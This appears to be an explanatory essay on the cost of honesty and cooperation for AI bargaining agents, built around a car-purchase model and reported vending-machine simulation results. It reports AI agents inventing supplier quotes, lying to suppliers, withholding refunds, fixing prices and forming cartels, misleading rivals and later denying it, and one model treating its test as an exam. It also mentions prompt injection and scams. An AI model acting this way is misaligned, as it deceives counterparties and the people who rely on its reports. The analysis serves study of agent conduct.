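An honest agent can still keep Maria's limit to itself, open low, point out the worn tyres, look for a real competing offer and walk away, but it can't invent facts. It can follow these rules even with w = 0 towards the seller.

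Generosity is different because it uses Maria's money. If the agent offers x dollars, the seller accepts with probability (x − 6,000)/3,000, and Maria gains 9,000 − x. An agent that maximises her expected gain plus w times the seller's offers

x = 6,000 + 3,000/(2 − w)

| w | Offer | Chance of a sale | Maria's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $7,500 | 50% | $750 | $375 |
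| 0.1 | $7,579 | 53% | $748 | $416 |
| 0.5 | $8,000 | 67% | $667 | $667 |
| 2/3 | $8,250 | 75% | $563 | $844 |
| 1 | $9,000 | 100% | $0 | $1,500 |

At w = 1, the weight that common reward gives every agent, the agent counts the seller's gain as much as Maria's. It offers whatever guarantees a sale, so Maria pays exactly what the car is worth to her. The combined gain is the largest in the table, but Maria gets none of it and would have good reason to look for another agent.

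However, a small weight of w = 0.1 costs Maria only about $2, and her agent would still refuse a trick that saved her $90 by costing the seller $1,000. Getting agents to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma takes a much larger weight. With the payoffs used earlier, it took w = 2/3, which would cost Maria a quarter of her expected gain here.

### Profit and conduct in the vending tests

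The vending-machine simulations seem to offer direct evidence of how much profit honesty costs an agent. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in the single-agent version, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. It also coordinated prices and avoided giving refunds, and TechRadar attributes its win to taking the instruction to maximise its balance very literally.

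But Opus 4.6 fixed prices in the Arena, where Futurism reports that it also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. These tactics can't have produced the $8,017, which came from the single-agent test, though unpaid refunds could have contributed.

The link between profit and misconduct looks even weaker in later models. The table combines the balances reported by TechRadar and by Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 with Andon Labs' descriptions of the models' behavior. The Arena results come from separate rounds.

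| Model | Balance when alone | Arena results | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | – | Avoided refunds, fixed prices, misled rivals |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Behind GPT-5.5, ahead of Opus 4.8 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | – | Ahead of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds, joined price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ahead of Fable 5 | No deception found, some price-fixing |
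| Claude Fable 5 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |

GPT-5.5 is the best example of a fairly honest agent that wins. It and Opus 4.7 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid them all and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which paid none. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* relays Andon Labs' view that GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won simply by charging less. GPT-5.5 did take part in some cartels when it played Opus 4.7, but it never accepted an invitation to collude in the five Arena games with Fable 5.

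Fable 5's results count against the idea that misconduct is profitable, because it finished behind Opus 4.8 in the Arena despite its misconduct. It told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In another set of business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. That gap is suggestive but not conclusive. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

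All three September models deceived their suppliers, but their profits differed widely. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when running a machine alone, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. Since all three lied, lying can't explain the gap of over $5,000 between the highest and lowest profits. General business skill probably matters much more than conduct, so we can learn little about the cost of honesty by comparing two different models.

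### Was Opus 4.8 too honest or too easy to fool?

Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 comes closer to a proper comparison, because Anthropic has named one thing it changed. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It found that this training also contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 no longer showed Opus 4.7's misconduct in the vending test, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

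Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". If the average covers five runs, this payment alone accounts for about $1,800 of the $7,945 gap between the two models.

Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, which matters a great deal when margins are thin. An agent that sells a soda for $2.50 makes $1.50 if it bought the soda for $1.00, but only $0.50 if it paid $2.00. An honest agent might have to give up some of this extra profit, because Opus 4.7 used invented quotes to get its discounts.

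Other losses had nothing to do with ethics. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales stopped because it considered this "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

The best evidence against scruple as the main cause comes from changing how much the models reasoned before acting:

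| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | $2,184 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | $7,945 |

Opus 4.8 nearly doubled its balance when it reasoned less. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At the Max setting, the model wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its working memory, so it had to compress its history more than twice as often and forgot more. If honesty cost Opus 4.8 the same amount at both settings, it could explain at most $2,184 of the gap at Max, or a little over a quarter. The true figure could be higher if honesty costs more in a larger business. The averages are also noisy, and Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,181 either way for Opus 4.7 at its best setting.

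Opus 4.8 wasn't especially scrupulous either. It raised its main drink prices by about 34% under one agreement and threatened rivals with a price war if they broke another. It turned down a cartel because, it said, colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that behaves well because it fears punishment may have a w of zero, so its losses are a poor measure of how much an agent would lose by caring about others.

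Outside the vending test, the better-behaved model was usually the more useful one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all its capability tests and most of its alignment measures, and was much less likely than any earlier model to fail to report flaws in code. On AutomationBench, where agents carry out office workflows in a simulated company, Opus 4.8 scored 15.5% and Opus 4.7 scored 9.9%. An agent that admits its mistakes is more useful to a customer who wants working software or correct records.

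However, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic says its safeguards eliminate the difference in practice. This vulnerability and the scams suggest that Opus 4.8 lost some of its resistance to manipulation.

### Too much suspicion is expensive as well

An agent can fail in the opposite way. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on the single-agent test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicions had some basis, since the test does include suppliers that cheat or go out of business, but they didn't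 help it make money.

In an invented example, a more sensible agent wants to buy $1,000 of stock that it can resell for $1,500, but one supplier in five will take the money and disappear.

| Approach | Expected profit |
| --- | --- |
| Order everything at once | $200 |
| Order $50 of stock, then the rest if it arrives | $390 |
| Never order more than $50 | $10 |

The trial order nearly doubles the trusting agent's profit, and the agent doesn't have to deceive anybody. Real fraudsters may fill a small first order to win a larger one, so an agent would sometimes need other checks, but those don't require dishonesty either.

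### When people let the AI do the cooperating

People can also exploit the agents they work with. Christoph Adami's group at Michigan State University simulated cooperation between people and AI, and found that AI that always cooperated did not make the people cooperate. The simulated people set their AI to cooperate while defecting themselves. AI that imitated its human partner did better.

An AI that copies its partner's last move is playing tit for tat. In a long game, a partner who keeps defecting against it does worse than one who cooperates. The AI can play this way without disliking its partner or ceasing to value cooperation.

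Real people could be more considerate towards a generous machine than simulated people are, or less considerate. But the incentive to take advantage of a generous agent is clear enough that a developer shouldn't expect its example to make people generous. The reciprocating agents described earlier avoid most of this problem, with a modest downside.

### Poor service without any generosity

Agents can also lose their users' money for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents shop for consumers and service agents represent competing businesses. The best models came close to the best possible result for consumers, but only when the search tool returned ideal results. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew.

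Every model also favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. If Maria's agent agrees to pay the first seller $8,500 when a slower one would have taken $7,500 for an equally good car, she loses $1,000. By comparison, putting a weight of 0.5 on the seller's payoff cost her $83 in the earlier example.

The agents in this market served their users badly because they were poor shoppers, not because they put the sellers first. A developer could make them far more useful by teaching them to wait and compare offers, without changing their objectives. Businesses would benefit too, since they now have more reason to reply quickly than to make good offers.

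### Whose money is it?

Maria might be happy to pay the seller an extra $500, perhaps because she knows him or dislikes bargaining hard with people who need the money. If she tells her agent so, it is following her wishes when it is generous. But if a developer picks a value of w during training and doesn't tell her, she can't tell whether a high price reflects the market or her agent's generosity to the seller.

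There is still a reasonable case for generous agents. Someone who buys one car and sells another on the terms in the first table expects to gain a total of $1,125 if all buyers' agents have w = 0, and $1,333 if they all have w = 0.5, because fewer sales fall through. But each buyer can still save $83 by switching to a selfish agent, which costs the seller $292. The agents' users therefore face a social dilemma too, and no developer can solve it by making only its own agents generous.

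Honesty doesn't raise the same conflict of loyalty. A human estate agent works for one side and can bargain hard for it, but the client isn't entitled to have the agent commit fraud. The vending agents tested this limit because, in some rounds, they had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their balance. An agent that took this literally might see paying a refund as disloyal to its principal. GPT-5.5 paid refunds anyway and won, though a principal might still have objected that it could have kept that money too.

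Telling the other side something can help it more than offering it money. If Maria's agent tells the seller that she would pay up to $9,000, the seller can ask for that much, and she loses her whole expected gain of $750. An agent that has learned to be open with everyone could make this mistake even if it never made a generous offer. Her agent can protect her without lying by declining to answer questions about her limit.

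### How large is the price?

The bidding contests described earlier are some evidence that cooperation puts an agent at a disadvantage in competitive settings. The same model won more often with a deception-guided strategy than with an honesty-guided one. Because only the strategy differed, this comparison is much better controlled than any contest between GPT-5.5 and a Claude model. But the client couldn't check any of the bidders' claims, which is when lying helps most, and even the honesty-guided bidders often lied.

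The opposite view is that an agent can be honest, reciprocate and resist manipulation without becoming much less useful. GPT-5.5's wins show that a mostly honest agent can beat a dishonest one, but GPT-5.5 might have earned even more by lying. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is more informative about training, but successive releases differ in many ways, and Anthropic removed the business training and the training against hostile agents at the same time. The cleanest comparison in the vending data is between effort settings, because the model stays the same, and it suggests that honesty was not the main reason for Opus 4.8's poor result.

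The second view is probably right about most paid work, where nobody gains by deceiving the agent and the customer wants the truth. In bargaining, the answer depends on what "cooperative" includes. Giving the seller's payoff a weight of 0.1 costs Maria almost nothing, but a weight near 1 gives away everything she stood to gain. Banning invented quotes costs her money whenever sellers would have believed them, though less if the agent can find real ones.

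The most direct test would be to run one model twice in the same market, once as usual and once with software that blocks false quotes and automatically pays valid refunds. The difference in profit would be what those two rules cost that model. The cost would be higher for a model like Opus 4.7, which relied on invented quotes, than for GPT-5.5, which already quoted real prices.

Developers haven't yet shown that they can reliably train an agent to be good at business, honest and unwilling to join cartels. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it was working on training that would improve business skills without bringing back the dishonesty. By September, Opus 5.5 was earning about three times as much as Opus 4.8 had at Max effort and had stopped joining cartels, but it was inventing quotes again.
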